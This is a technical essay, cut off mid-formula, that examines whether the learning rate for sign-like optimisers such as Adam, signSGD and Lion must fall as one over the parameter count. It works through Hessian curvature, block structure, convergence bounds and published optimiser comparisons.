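# Must the learning rate shrink as a model grows? The one-over-dimension argument for sign-like optimisers and the practice of large-scale training

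## The learning rate, the gradient, the Hessian and sign-like optimisers

The learning rate sets how far a neural network's parameters move at each step of training. Engineers choose it before the run starts. A rate that is too low leaves the network undertrained at the end of the run, while one that is too high makes training erratic or causes it to collapse. A full run of a large language model costs too much to repeat at ten different learning rates, so laboratories tune the rate on small models and then need a rule for carrying the result over to large ones. One theoretical rule ties the learning rate to the number of parameters.

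### Loss, gradient and Hessian

The parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts, and N is their number. The loss measures how badly the network does its task. For a language model it is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token (a word or piece of a word) that came next. Papers often report the perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss. A perplexity of 22 means that the model's uncertainty is about that of an even choice among 22 tokens.

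Two parameters are enough to show the machinery. Take the loss

L(w₁, w₂) = 5w₁² + 2w₁w₂ + w₂²

which is lowest at (0, 0), and start at (1, 1), where L = 8. The gradient g is the list of slopes, one for each parameter. Here it is (10w₁ + 2w₂, 2w₁ + 2w₂), or (12, 4) at the starting point, so a small change in w₁ affects the loss three times as much as the same change in w₂. The Hessian H is the table of second derivatives, which record how fast each slope changes as each parameter moves. Its rows in this example are (10, 2) and (2, 2). The diagonal entries 10 and 2 are the curvatures along w₁ and w₂ separately, while the off-diagonal 2s mean that moving one parameter changes the slope in the other. A model with N parameters has N² such entries. At a billion parameters that makes 10¹⁸, and nobody writes the table out.

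Gradient descent, the oldest method, subtracts the gradient times the learning rate η:

w ← w − ηg

With η = 0.1, the first step goes from (1, 1) to (−0.2, 0.6), and the loss drops from 8 to 0.32. With η = 0.3, the step overshoots to (−2.6, −0.2), where the loss is nearly 35. The gradient gives the slope only at the starting point, and the curvature changes the slope along the way. In real training, each step estimates the gradient from a batch, a small random sample of the data, so the estimate is noisy. The method is then called stochastic gradient descent, or SGD.

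SignSGD keeps only the sign of each slope:

w ← w − η sign(g)

From (1, 1) with η = 0.1, sign descent moves both parameters by 0.1, to (0.9, 0.9), although one slope is three times the other. Bernstein, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *signSGD*, studied the method partly to reduce communication, since machines that train a model together can then send each other one bit per parameter. They also studied Signum, which averages recent gradients (a technique called momentum) and then takes the sign of the average.

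If s is the vector of gradient signs, the curvature along the sign step is sᵀHs, the sum of the entries of H, each multiplied by the signs for its row and column. In the example, s = (1, 1) and the sum is 10 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 16. If s were (1, −1), the off-diagonal entries would be subtracted and the sum would be 10 − 2 − 2 + 2 = 8.

### Adam, Lion and Muon

Language models mostly train with Adam, which Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, introduced, or with AdamW, a version that also shrinks the weights slightly at every step (weight decay). Adam keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of the gradient and one of its square:

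m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − η m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

The constants β₁ and β₂ set how quickly the influence of past gradients fades from the averages, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Both averages start at zero and would be too small at first, so at step t Adam divides m by 1 − β₁ᵗ and v by 1 − β₂ᵗ, which gives m̂ and v̂. Kingma and Ba proposed β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸. Engineers who train language models more often set β₂ to 0.95.

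If β₁, β₂ and ε are all zero, the averages contain only the current gradient, and the update becomes g/√(g²), which is the sign of g. The same thing happens with ordinary settings on the first step, where m̂ = g and v̂ = g² (neglecting ε), and whenever a parameter's gradient stays constant for long enough. Multiplying every gradient by a thousand doesn't change the update, because the factor cancels between numerator and denominator. A parameter with a tiny gradient can therefore move as far as one with a huge gradient. Kingma and Ba describe η as an approximate bound on how far each parameter moves per step. The exception is a parameter whose gradient has been zero until now, which can move by about three times η at their default settings.

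Noise makes the steps smaller. When a parameter's gradient keeps changing sign, the positive and negative values cancel in m but their squares do not cancel in v. Balles and Hennig (2017), in *Dissecting Adam*, accordingly split the update into a direction, which is a sign, and a size, which depends on the relative variance of the gradient. For β₁ = β₂, Orvieto and Gower (2025), in *In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce*, made the split exact (again without ε and the start-up correction):

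update = sign(m) / √(1 + σ²/m²)

where σ² is a running estimate of the gradient's variance. With no noise this is a full sign step. With σ equal to m in size it is 0.71 of one, and with σ five times as large, about 0.2.

*AdaMuon* (2025) gives about 0.2 as the root-mean-square size of Adam's update in practice, before multiplication by η, so a typical Adam step is about a fifth the size of a sign step. Pure noise would produce nearly the same number. If successive gradients were independent with mean zero, averaging them with β₁ = 0.9 would reduce their typical size to √(0.1/1.9), or about 0.23, of its original value. A constant factor of five doesn't affect how η should scale with model size, because it changes the right η by the same factor for every model. It would matter if the factor changed with model size, which could happen if larger models train on larger and so less noisy batches.

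*Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2023) describes Lion, an optimiser found by automated search. Lion takes the sign of a blend of the current gradient and a running average of past gradients. Every entry of its update is +1 or −1, so it needs a smaller learning rate than Adam.

Muon works on a whole weight matrix at once. It sets the singular values of the averaged gradient matrix (the factors by which the matrix stretches space) to roughly one and keeps the directions. PyTorch's *Muon* page documents an option to rescale the result so that its typical entry has size 0.2, matching AdamW's. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports that Muon equalled or beat AdamW on models of 30 and 72 billion parameters.

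### How close Adam is to a sign method

Theorists often analyse signSGD in place of Adam because the algebra is easier, as *Scaling Laws of SignSGD in Linear Regression* (2026) notes. Decent evidence supports this substitution. *The Geometry of Sign Gradient Descent* (2020) describes an experiment that kept Adam's signs but randomly shuffled the noise-dependent step sizes among the parameters. Training went about as well as before, which suggests that Adam's performance depends mostly on the signs.

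*Noise Is Not the Main Factor Behind the Gap* (Kunstner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) varied the batch size on small language tasks, up to the full dataset, and retuned the learning rate each time. Sign descent did badly with small batches, sometimes worse than SGD, but came close to Adam when every step used the full dataset and so had no sampling noise. We would expect this from the formula above, because Adam's damping disappears without noise.

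Orvieto and Gower ran the most thorough comparison, training over 1,300 language models. Their main setting was a transformer of about 160 million parameters, trained on 3.2 billion tokens from web text and other sources in roughly 6,200 steps. Each step used 256 sequences of 2,048 tokens. They ran Adam 200 times over a grid of learning rates and averaging constants and Signum 70 times, then repeated the best configurations with three random initialisations. The table shows perplexity on held-out text, with two-standard-deviation intervals.

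| Optimiser | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| SGD with momentum | 53.62 ± 5.14 |
| SGD, whole gradient clipped to a maximum length | 37.76 ± 0.61 |
| SignSGD, with momentum applied after the sign | 36.78 ± 0.57 |
| SGD, each coordinate clipped | 33.40 ± 0.39 |
| RMSprop (Adam with β₁ = 0) | 27.04 ± 0.34 |
| Signum | 23.23 ± 0.16 |
| Adam | 21.86 ± 0.21 |

Signum closes 96% of the perplexity gap between SGD and Adam. This slightly overstates its benefit, because unclipped SGD is a weak baseline. Measured from SGD with clipped coordinates, Signum closes 88% of the gap. The remaining gap is small but well outside the spread between initialisations, and Adam reached Signum's final perplexity with three quarters of the training budget. It also matters a great deal whether the gradients are averaged before or after taking signs. Averaging first gives a perplexity of 23.23, compared with 36.78 for taking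 signs first.

The gap between Signum and Adam remained on a second dataset without weight decay. With sequences of 512 tokens it shrank to 0.7 points of perplexity, which may explain why *Deconstructing What Makes a Good Optimizer for Language Models* (Zhao and colleagues, 2024) found the two about equal. Orvieto and Gower also tried replacing the variance term in Adam's denominator with a fixed constant, and gained little over Signum. Adam's advantage therefore seems to come from damping that follows the noise in each parameter as it changes. However, they tested Signum only at the 160-million size, so their results don't show whether its disadvantage grows or shrinks with N.

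The one-over-dimension argument requires Adam's steps to be roughly the same size in every coordinate, whatever the gradient's scale, but it does not require Signum to train models as good as Adam's. *Revisiting the Adam-SGD Gap in LLM Pre-Training* (2026) supports this emphasis on step size, which it finds accounts for much of the difference between Adam and SGD. Adam multiplies the averaged gradient by a factor orders of magnitude larger than SGD's learning rate, and most of the gap closes once clipping lets SGD take much larger steps.

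### Parameter count, width and depth

N is the dimension of the space in which the optimiser moves, but engineers build a model by choosing its width and depth. Width, n, is the number of units in a layer, and depth is the number of layers. In a standard transformer each layer has four n × n matrices for attention, the operation that passes information between tokens, and a feed-forward block with about 8n² weights. That makes 12n² per layer:

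N ≈ 12 × depth × n² + embeddings

The embeddings are tables that turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into token probabilities. Orvieto and Gower's smaller model has 12 layers, a width of 768 and a vocabulary of 50,280. The formula gives 85 million weights in the layers and 77 million in two separate embedding tables, for a total of 162 million.

Doubling the width n at fixed depth roughly quadruples the parameter count N once most of the parameters are in the layers. Most scaling rules for the learning rate have the form η ∝ Nᵇ, where b is the scaling exponent. A learning rate that falls as 1/n therefore has b = −1/2 if only the width grows, and b = −1/3 if depth grows in proportion to width. For a model with 100 times the parameters, b = −1 divides the learning rate by 100, b = −1/2 divides it by 10, and b = −0.1 divides it by only about 1.6.

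### The one-step limit and the best learning rate

"The largest learning rate that works" can mean two things. One is the one-step limit, the learning rate above which a single step raises the loss, judged from the gradient and Hessian at the current point. In the two-parameter example, a sign step from (1, 1) with η = 1 lands on the minimum. A step with η = 2 lands on (−1, −1), where the loss is 8, the same as at the start, so the one-step limit is 2.

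The limit falls from 2 as the run nears the minimum. At (0.1, 0.1) the slopes are ten times smaller than at (1, 1) and the curvature is the same, so the limit is 0.2. A run with η = 0.3 passes through (0.7, 0.7) and (0.4, 0.4) to (0.1, 0.1), overshoots to (−0.2, −0.2), and then alternates between those last two points. Every second step exceeds the limit and raises the loss. The run has cut the loss from 8 to between 0.08 and 0.32, and a smaller η near the end would bring it closer to zero. For this reason engineers vary the learning rate on a schedule. Orvieto and Gower raised it steadily over the first tenth of training and then lowered it along a cosine curve to 10⁻⁵. A single learning rate quoted for such a run is usually the peak.

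The best learning rate is the peak value that gives the lowest loss at the end of the run. It depends on the number of steps, the batch size and the schedule, and people find it by trying several values. It need not equal the one-step limit at any particular moment. It may be lower because of noise, or higher because large steps can help the run overall even when some of them raise the loss. Networks trained by plain gradient descent often settle into a regime of the second kind, in which the loss goes up and down over short stretches but falls over longer ones, as *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* (2026) summarises. Applying a theorem about the one-step limit to the best learning rate therefore requires a further argument.

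For sign-like optimisers, the one-step limit on the learning rate scales as the number of parameters to the power −1, so a model with a thousand times the parameters should need a learning rate a thousand times smaller. In practice, engineers reduce the learning rate far more slowly as large language models grow.

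## The argument for a learning rate proportional to one over the parameter count

A sign step lowers the loss through the slopes and raises it through the curvature. The slopes contribute one term for each of the N parameters, and the curvature contributes one for each of the N² entries of the Hessian. If all the curvature terms raise the loss, the ratio of the curvature's effect to the slopes' effect grows in proportion to N, so a larger model needs a proportionally smaller learning rate to keep the two in balance.

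### From a single step to a limit on η

For a small change Δ in the parameters, the second-order approximation to the loss is

L(w + Δ) ≈ L(w) + gᵀΔ + ½ΔᵀHΔ

The term gᵀΔ multiplies each slope by the movement of its parameter and adds the results. A sign step has Δ = −ηs, where s is the vector of gradient signs. Each slope times its own sign is its absolute value, so gᵀs is the sum of the absolute slopes, written ‖g‖₁. In the curvature term the two minus signs cancel. This leaves

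change in loss ≈ −η‖g‖₁ + (η²/2)sᵀHs

When sᵀHs is positive, the loss falls only if

η < 2‖g‖₁ / (sᵀHs)

This is the one-step limit. The loss falls most at half the limit, by ‖g‖₁²/(2sᵀHs). In the two-parameter example at (1, 1), ‖g‖₁ and sᵀHs are both 16, which gives the limit of 2 found earlier. If sᵀHs is zero or negative, the approximation gives no limit.

Now suppose that every slope has the same size γ, and that every entry of the Hessian has size h and the right sign to make its term in sᵀHs positive. Then ‖g‖₁ = Nγ and sᵀHs = N²h, and the limit becomes

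2Nγ / (N²h) = 2γ / (hN)

If γ and h stay fixed as the model grows, the scaling exponent is −1. The table shows this calculation for γ = h = 0.001.

| | N = 1,000 | N = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| ‖g‖₁ | 1 | 1,000 |
| sᵀHs | 1,000 | 1,000,000,000 |
| One-step limit | 0.002 | 0.000002 |
| Change in loss at η = 0.001 | −0.0005 | +499 |
| Change in loss at η = 0.000001 | −0.000001 | −0.0005 |

The ideal learning rate is 0.001 for the small model and a thousand times lower for the large one, which would do very badly at 0.001. When each model uses its ideal rate, both gain the same amount per step.

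A simple loss with this Hessian shows where the factor of N comes from. Let u be the sum of all the parameters, each multiplied by a fixed +1 or −1, and let the loss be hu²/2. Every slope then has size h|u| and every Hessian entry has size h. The numbers in the table correspond to u = 1. A sign step moves each of the N parameters by η, and each movement pushes u towards zero, so u changes by ηN. Moving u from 1 to 0 in one step therefore requires a learning rate of 1/N, which is one thousandth for a thousand parameters and one millionth for a million.

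### Gradient descent has the same problem on this Hessian

Plain gradient descent takes the step Δ = −ηg, which changes the loss by about −η‖g‖₂² + (η²/2)gᵀHg, where ‖g‖₂² is the sum of the squared slopes. In the uniform case, ‖g‖₂² = Nγ² and gᵀHg = N²hγ², so the limit on η is 2/(hN). With h = 0.001, this limit is 2 for the small model and 0.002 for the large one, again a thousandfold drop.

When the slope along every parameter has size γ, a sign step with learning rate η is the same as a gradient step with learning rate η/γ. The argument is usually presented with this uniform case, which therefore applies to SGD as much as to Adam or signSGD. If it described real networks, SGD would also need a learning rate proportional to 1/N.

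Gradient descent and sign descent behave differently when only a few parameters have appreciable slopes. Suppose the Hessian has h on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and one slope has size γ while the others are tiny but not zero. Gradient descent moves essentially one parameter. Sign descent moves all N parameters by η, and every movement increases the loss through curvature, but only one has a slope large enough to reduce the loss appreciably.

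| Hessian | Slopes | Limit for sign descent | Limit for gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All entries of size h, all adding up | All of size γ | 2γ/(hN) | 2/(hN) |
| h on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere | All of size γ | 2γ/h | 2/h |
| h on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere | One of size γ, the rest negligible | 2γ/(hN) | 2/h |

Real gradients don't seem to look like the last row, which would give sign methods in particular a reason to need a 1/N rate. Bernstein and colleagues measured the density of the gradient, ‖g‖₁²/(N‖g‖₂²), which equals 1 when all slopes have the same size and 1/N when only one is non-zero. They trained a small image classifier, ResNet-20, computed the density on the full dataset at every epoch (one pass through the data), and found that the gradient stayed dense throughout. It was also dense at the start of training in a range of other networks. At constant density,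 ‖g‖₁ grows in proportion to N times the root-mean-square slope, as it does when all slopes are equal.

### The four premises

The exponent of −1 rests on four premises:

1. Every coordinate moves by about η at each step.
2. The Hessian's entries add up along the update, so that sᵀHs grows as N².
3. The typical sizes of the gradient and Hessian entries, γ and h, do not change with N.
4. Every step must lower the loss at the present curvature.

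The experiments comparing Adam with sign methods give reasonable support to the premise that all parameters move by roughly the same amount. The other premises are less certain. Positive and negative Hessian entries may largely cancel, their sizes may depend on layer width, and a run may end well even though some steps raised the loss.

If ‖g‖₁ grows as Nᵃ and sᵀHs grows as Nᶜ, the one-step limit scales as Nᵃ⁻ᶜ. Setting a = 1 and c = 2, as the argument does, gives a limit proportional to 1/N. With a diagonal Hessian and slopes of constant size, a and c are both 1 and the limit does not depend on N. If a = 1, values of c between 1 and 2 give exponents between 0 and −1. The derivation does not determine which exponent applies, so the growth of the two sums has to be measured.

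### Guarantees from worst-case curvature

The calculation so far uses the Hessian at one point and ignores how the curvature changes along the step. Convergence theorems instead use a constant that covers the worst case. *The Geometry of Sign Gradient Descent* argues that the natural condition for sign methods is ℓ∞-smoothness:

‖g(w′) − g(w)‖₁ ≤ L∞ ‖w′ − w‖∞

The norm on the right is the largest change in any single parameter. On the left stands the sum of the absolute changes in all the slopes. L∞ therefore caps the total change in the slopes per unit of parameter movement. For a sign step the largest parameter change is η, and the condition implies

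L(w − ηs) ≤ L(w) − η‖g‖₁ + (η²/2)L∞

This is the earlier formula with L∞ in place of sᵀHs. Any learning rate below 2‖g‖₁/L∞ is certain to lower the loss, and the guaranteed drop is largest at ‖g‖₁/L∞.

L∞ is at least as large as sᵀHs for every sign pattern s at every point in the parameter space. In the two-parameter example it is 16, the curvature along (1, 1). Along (1, −1) the curvature is only 8, so the guarantee covers only learning rates up to half the actual limit. The theorem guarantees that the loss falls at rates below 2‖g‖₁/L∞, but the loss may still fall at higher rates. Because a theorem of this kind cannot prove that a large learning rate fails, it gives weaker support to the 1/N rule than its form suggests. It is also hard to check how loose the bound is for a real network, because computing the constant for a given Hessian is NP-hard. The paper's experiments computed it by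 trying all 2ᴺ sign patterns on small problems.

The paper also shows that L∞ lies between λ and Nλ, where λ is the corresponding bound for gradient descent (for a quadratic loss, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, meaning the loss's curvature in its most sharply curved direction). The factor of N in Nλ does not by itself give the 1/N rule, since L∞ equals Nλ both when the exponent is 0 and when it is −1. With h on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, λ = h and L∞ = Nh, and the N cancels with the one in ‖g‖₁ = Nγ. With all entries adding up, λ = Nh and L∞ = N²h, so one factor of N remains after cancelling. In these two cases, the exponent depends on whether the largest eigenvalue grows with the model.

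### The whole-run bound of Bernstein and colleagues

Bernstein and colleagues gave each parameter its own curvature bound Lᵢ, and the sum ΣLᵢ plays the part of L∞. Their analysis also includes noise. If σᵢ is the standard deviation of slope i across single training examples, a batch of size B gives that slope the wrong sign with probability at most σᵢ/(|gᵢ|√B). Mistakes are therefore rare where slopes are large, and cheap where slopes are small. The expected change in loss is at most

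−η‖g‖₁ + 2η‖σ‖₁/√B + (η²/2)ΣLᵢ

For a run of K steps with batches of size K, their theorem sets

η = 1 / √(K ΣLᵢ)

and proves that the average of ‖g‖₁ over the run is, in expectation, at most

(1/√K) × [√(ΣLᵢ) × (L₀ − L* + ½) + 2‖σ‖₁]

where L₀ is the starting loss and L* a lower bound on the loss. The ½ in this expression comes from curvature. At the chosen rate, the curvature term adds at most 1/(2K) to the loss per step, which makes ½ over K steps. The proof therefore does not require every step to lower the loss. It only limits how much the rises can add up to.

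The theorem and the one-step calculation give different exponents in the important case where each Lᵢ is independent of model size. In the theorem, ΣLᵢ then grows as N and the learning rate falls as N to the power −1/2, whereas the one-step limit for a diagonal Hessian did not fall at all. The difference arises because the one-step calculation held the typical slope γ fixed, which makes ‖g‖₁ proportional to N. Over a whole run, however, the loss can fall only by L₀ − L*, and slopes that large would use up that drop within a few steps. Without noise, the theorem's bound on the average ‖g‖₁ grows only as √N, and dividing this by a curvature sum proportional to N gives the exponent −1/2.

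If all the Hessian entries add up rather than cancel, the smallest valid choice is Lᵢ = hN for every parameter. The Lᵢ then sum to hN², so the theorem's rate falls as 1/N. The corresponding theorem for SGD with large batches uses a rate of one over the largest Lᵢ, which is 1/(hN) here. This Hessian again produces the 1/N rule for both methods.

### Tomihari and Sato's theorem

A more recent result has the parameter count visibly in the denominator. Tomihari and Sato (2025), in *Understanding Transformer Optimization via Gradient Heterogeneity*, study sign descent during fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model on a smaller task. They write P for the parameter count N. Their Theorem 4.7, for gradients without noise, lets the learning rate go up to the smaller of two terms:

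‖g‖₁ / (Λ_P · P)  and  √(‖g‖₁ / (ρ P^(3/2)))

The definition of Λ_P starts by dividing the parameters into blocks, such as the separate weight matrices. Each block has its own part of the Hessian, and the size of that part's largest eigenvalue measures the block's worst curvature. Λ_P is the average of these values, weighted by the number of parameters in each block, at the point in the fine-tuning region where that average is greatest.

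The proof follows the one-step calculation. Within a block of P_b parameters, the sign vector has squared length P_b, so the block contributes at most P_b times its largest eigenvalue to sᵀHs. Summing these bounds gives Λ_P · P, which replaces sᵀHs in the calculation. The theorem assumes that the part of the Hessian outside the blocks, which couples different blocks, has a norm below a third of Λ_P. If the learning rate is within both limits, each step lowers the loss by at least η‖g‖₁/6.

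A nine-parameter example from the paper shows how Λ_P depends on the way eigenvalues are grouped. The Hessian has three blocks of three, with eigenvalues 1, 2, 3, 99, 100, 101, 4,998, 4,999 and 5,000. If each block holds eigenvalues of similar size, the largest in each are 3, 101 and 5,000, and Λ_P is about 1,701. If each block mixes small, medium and large values, the largest are 4,998, 4,999 and 5,000, and Λ_P is 4,999. For the same ‖g‖₁, the first arrangement allows a learning rate almost three times as high, although the eigenvalues and the parameter count are identical. In the paper's runs, sign descent also reached a small gradient in fewer steps with the first arrangement.

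Read quickly, ‖g‖₁/(Λ_P · P) looks like a 1/P law. But ‖g‖₁ is a sum of P absolute slopes, so ‖g‖₁/P is simply the average absolute slope:

‖g‖₁ / (Λ_P · P) = (average absolute slope) / Λ_P

P no longer appears explicitly in the limit, so whether the permitted learning rate falls with model size depends on the average slope and Λ_P. If all the Hessian entries add up within a single block, Λ_P = hP and the limit is γ/(hP), which scales with P to the power −1. If the model grows by adding blocks of the same size and curvature, Λ_P and the limit stay constant, provided that the curvature between blocks remains small.

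Naganuma, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Batch Sizes Using Non-Euclidean Gradient Noise Scales*, reach a formula of the same shape for signSGD with noisy gradients. They replace the Hessian with the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the curvature term is Nη²/2. The rate with the best guaranteed progress is then

η = (‖g‖₁/N) × (1 − ‖σ‖₁/(√B ‖g‖₁))

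The first factor is again the average absolute slope. The second is a penalty for noise, which weakens as the batch grows. For example, if ‖σ‖₁ is eight times ‖g‖₁, the second factor is 0.5 at a batch size of 256 and 0.75 at 1,024. Parameter count and batch size can therefore have opposite effects on the learning rate when they increase together, as they usually do in large runs.

Tomihari and Sato also report a measurement that bears on how Λ_P might grow. They plotted each block's top Hessian eigenvalue against its parameter count in fine-tuned language and image models and saw no clear relation. If the Hessian entries within a block had a constant size and all added up, blocks with more parameters would have larger top eigenvalues, so the result counts against the simplest version of the argument, but only moderately. The plots compare blocks inside one network, which differ in function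 as well as size, and they don't show what happens to a given block when the whole network grows.

The square-root term in the theorem accounts for the change in curvature along the step. The constant ρ limits how fast the Hessian can change as the parameters move. A sign step has Euclidean length η√P, so the error in the second-order approximation is at most ρη³P^(3/2)/6. If the average slope and ρ stay constant, the square-root term falls as P^(−1/4), or by a factor of about 5.6 for a thousandfold increase in parameters. If Λ_P also stays constant, this term eventually becomes the tighter of the two as P grows, so the theorem's limit on the learning rate can fall even where the second-order limit is flat. Tomihari and Sato expect the linear term to dominate in fine-tuning, because gradients there are typically small.

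### Scaling the learning rate by ‖g‖₁

All these one-step formulas make the ideal learning rate proportional to ‖g‖₁, whereas ordinary signSGD uses a rate fixed in advance. The scaled version is

w ← w − c‖g‖₁ sign(g)

with a constant c. In the two-parameter example, c = 1/16 gives a rate of 1 at (1, 1) and 0.1 at (0.1, 0.1), and reaches the minimum from either point in one step. The fixed rate of 0.3 ended up jumping back and forth across it. More generally, for a smooth loss without noise, *The Geometry of Sign Gradient Descent* points out that the scaled method converges with a constant c, while the unscaled method needs a decreasing learning rate.

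Engineers seldom use the scaled version, as Naganuma and colleagues note. *The Geometry of Sign Gradient Descent* suggests several reasons. A single batch may give a poor estimate of the true ‖g‖₁, and a hand-tuned schedule already lowers the rate during training. Curvature may also be greater where gradients are larger. If it can grow in proportion to ‖g‖₁, the ideal learning rate rises with ‖g‖₁ while gradients are small and then levels off. In that case, a constant rate would work well while gradients are large, and scaling would help mainly near a minimum.

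Tomihari and Sato tested scaled signSGD by fine-tuning a language model, RoBERTa-Base, on text classification tasks and two image models, ViT-Base and ResNet18, on pictures of flowers and aircraft. They used five random seeds and chose each optimiser's learning rate, or the constant c, by a grid search on training loss. Scaled signSGD trained both RoBERTa and ViT reliably. SGD trained ViT but failed to train RoBERTa to judge whether one sentence follows from another, a task with 2,241 training examples. On that task, ordinary signSGD also came close to Adam with a suitable schedule, so a good schedule may provide much of the scaling's benefit.

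These results support scaling the learning rate with ‖g‖₁ during fine-tuning, but they do not test the dependence on parameter count. The paper searched for c instead of calculating it as 1/(Λ_P · P), and it used only one size of each model. It also did not apply the scaled method to pre-training, the long initial run at the centre of the dispute over the 1/N rule. The only language model it trained from scratch, a small GPT on the works of Shakespeare, used ordinary signSGD and finished with a training loss of 0.82, between Adam's 0.69 and SGD's 0.96.

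## When the entries of the Hessian add up and when they cancel

The 1/N rule requires the curvature along the update, sᵀHs, to grow as N². The size of the Hessian's entries does not determine this curvature, because positive and negative terms in the sum sᵀHs can cancel.

### Four Hessians with entries of equal size

Suppose every non-zero entry has size h and every slope has size γ, so that ‖g‖₁ = Nγ. The examples below use a million parameters and γ = h = 0.001.

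| Hessian | sᵀHs | One-step limit in the example | Scaling exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All entries add up | hN² | 0.000002 | −1 |
| Diagonal | hN | 2 | 0 |
| Random signs, unrelated to the update | of order hN, positive or negative | around 1, or no limit | 0 |
| Random signs, worst possible update | between 1.1 and 2 times hN^(3/2) | 0.001 to 0.002 | −1/2 |

With random signs, each of the N(N − 1)/2 pairs of parameters contributes +2h or −2h. A sum of random signs grows as the square root of the number of terms, so the pairs' total typically has a magnitude of about 1.4hN. A positive diagonal adds hN. The overall sum is negative about a quarter of the time, and then the second-order approximation sets no limit on the learning rate.

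The worst update for such a Hessian is much worse than a typical one. One can build a bad update by choosing the signs in s one parameter at a time, so that each new parameter's cross terms with the earlier ones add up to a positive number. This already gives about 1.1hN^(3/2). No choice of signs can give more than about 2hN^(3/2), because the largest eigenvalue is about 2h√N and s has squared length N.

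So the exponent can be 0, −1/2 or −1 even when the entries are all of comparable size. Real updates probably fall between the two random cases. The gradient depends on the Hessian, so its signs are not independent of the entries, but the optimiser isn't searching for the direction of greatest curvature.

### If the curvature is never negative

A good reply is that a Hessian with random signs has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, whereas a loss at its minimum does not curve downwards in any direction. This condition rules out most sign patterns. For example, suppose a Hessian for three parameters has 1s on the diagonal and off-diagonal entries of 1, 1 and −1 for the pairs (1,2), (1,3) and (2,3). The curvature along (1, −1, −1) is then 3 − 6 = −3, so this cannot be the Hessian at a minimum.

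If all entries of the Hessian H have absolute value h and no direction has negative curvature, then H = haaᵀ, where a is a vector whose entries are each +1 or −1. This matrix has rank one, so the loss curves along a and is flat in every direction perpendicular to it. On a quadratic loss with this Hessian, the gradient is a multiple of a, so s equals a or −a. Each of the N² terms in sᵀHs then equals h, so the sum is hN², and the 1/N rule follows.

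The reply still holds if the off-diagonal entries are only a fixed fraction c of the diagonal ones. The curvature along a is then hN(1 − c) + chN², so with c = 0.01 and a million parameters, the cross terms add up to about ten thousand times the diagonal terms. The reply would fail if c shrank as models grew, or if the Hessian had a lot of negative curvature.

Real networks start training with plenty of negative curvature. *Why Transformers Need Adam* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) estimated the Hessian eigenvalues of several transformers and image classifiers at four points in training. At initialisation the eigenvalues lay roughly symmetrically around zero, which fits the random-sign picture better than the rank-one picture. Most of the negative eigenvalues disappeared during training, leaving many small eigenvalues and some large outliers. The assumption of non-negative curvature therefore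 becomes more reasonable later in a run, but the assumption of equal entries does not, as the block structure of these Hessians will show.

### The gradient and the Hessian are not independent

The derivation of the 1/N rule fixed the slope γ and the curvature h separately. On a quadratic loss this isn't possible, because the gradient is g = Hδ, where δ is the vector from the minimum to the current parameters. Since ‖g‖₁ = sᵀg, the one-step limit becomes

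2sᵀHδ / (sᵀHs)

If every parameter lies the same distance r from its value at the minimum, and each slope has the same sign as its parameter's displacement, then δ = rs and the limit is 2r for any Hessian and any N. In the rank-one case each slope has size hNr, so ‖g‖₁ and sᵀHs both grow as N² and their ratio does not depend on N. In the two-parameter example, the limit was 2 at (1, 1) and 0.2 at (0.1, 0.1), as this formula gives.

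On the rank-one loss hu²/2, fixing both γ and h also fixes u, the signed sum of the distances. If a thousand times as many parameters contribute to the same u, each has only a thousandth as far to go, so it is unsurprising that the learning rate must be a thousand times smaller. In an intermediate case, each parameter is a distance r away but the directions are random relative to a, so u grows as √N and the limit falls as 1/√N.

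When δ = rs, the rank-one loss is hN²r²/2, which grows as N² if r and h are fixed. An untrained language model, however, has a loss near the logarithm of its vocabulary size whatever its parameter count, so h or r must shrink as N grows. Either h falls as 1/N² and both r and the limit stay constant, or h stays constant and r falls as 1/N, which brings back the 1/N rule. Which of these happens depends on how the network's initial weights and outputs scale with its width, which the quadratic alone doesn't determine.

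### Blocks

Zhang and colleagues also computed the full Hessian of a network with 8 hidden neurons at 1%, 50% and 100% of training. The large entries sat in square blocks along the diagonal, and the entries elsewhere were much smaller. *Towards Quantifying the Hessian Structure of Neural Networks* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the same pattern in networks with one hidden layer. There is one block for each hidden neuron and one for each output class, so a network with 8 hidden neurons and 100 classes has 108 blocks. The paper also cites reports of similar structure in the language models GPT-2 and OPT-125M.

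If the entries within blocks of k parameters add up and the rest are zero, each of the N/k blocks contributes hk². The sum is hNk and the one-step limit is

2γ / (hk)

The learning-rate limit now depends on the block size k instead of the parameter count N. In Tomihari and Sato's theorem, this Hessian has Λ_P = hk, which also gives a constant limit when the block size is constant. A hidden neuron's block contains its incoming weights, whose number grows in proportion to the width n, so the limit falls as 1/n, or as N^(−1/2) at fixed depth. If blocks were as large as whole weight matrices, the limit would again fall as 1/N.

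Dong and colleagues explained how the pattern arises at random initialisation by proving that, in simple networks, the off-diagonal blocks shrink relative to the diagonal ones as the number of classes C grows. The ratio falls as 1/√C among the hidden neurons' weights and as 1/C among the output weights. In a language model, C is the vocabulary size, about 32,000 for Llama 2 and 128,000 for DeepSeek-V3. When they trained their networks with the usual classification loss, a striped pattern linking the two layers also faded. Zhang (2026), in *On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers*, likewise describes the Hessian as moving towards near-block-diagonal form during training.

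Even when the Hessian is nearly block-diagonal, the small entries outside the blocks can outweigh the blocks because there are so many of them. Suppose these entries have size εh and all add up. They contribute about εhN², compared with hNk from the blocks. For a billion parameters in blocks of a thousand, the outside entries dominate once ε exceeds one in a million, which is too small to see in any picture of the matrix. But if their signs are unrelated to the update, they contribute only about εhN, which is negligible.

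A formula that Zhang and colleagues restate gives some idea of which is more likely. It covers a network with one hidden layer and a yes-or-no output. For a single training example, the Hessian block linking neurons i and j is

p(1 − p) vᵢvⱼ φ′ᵢφ′ⱼ xxᵀ

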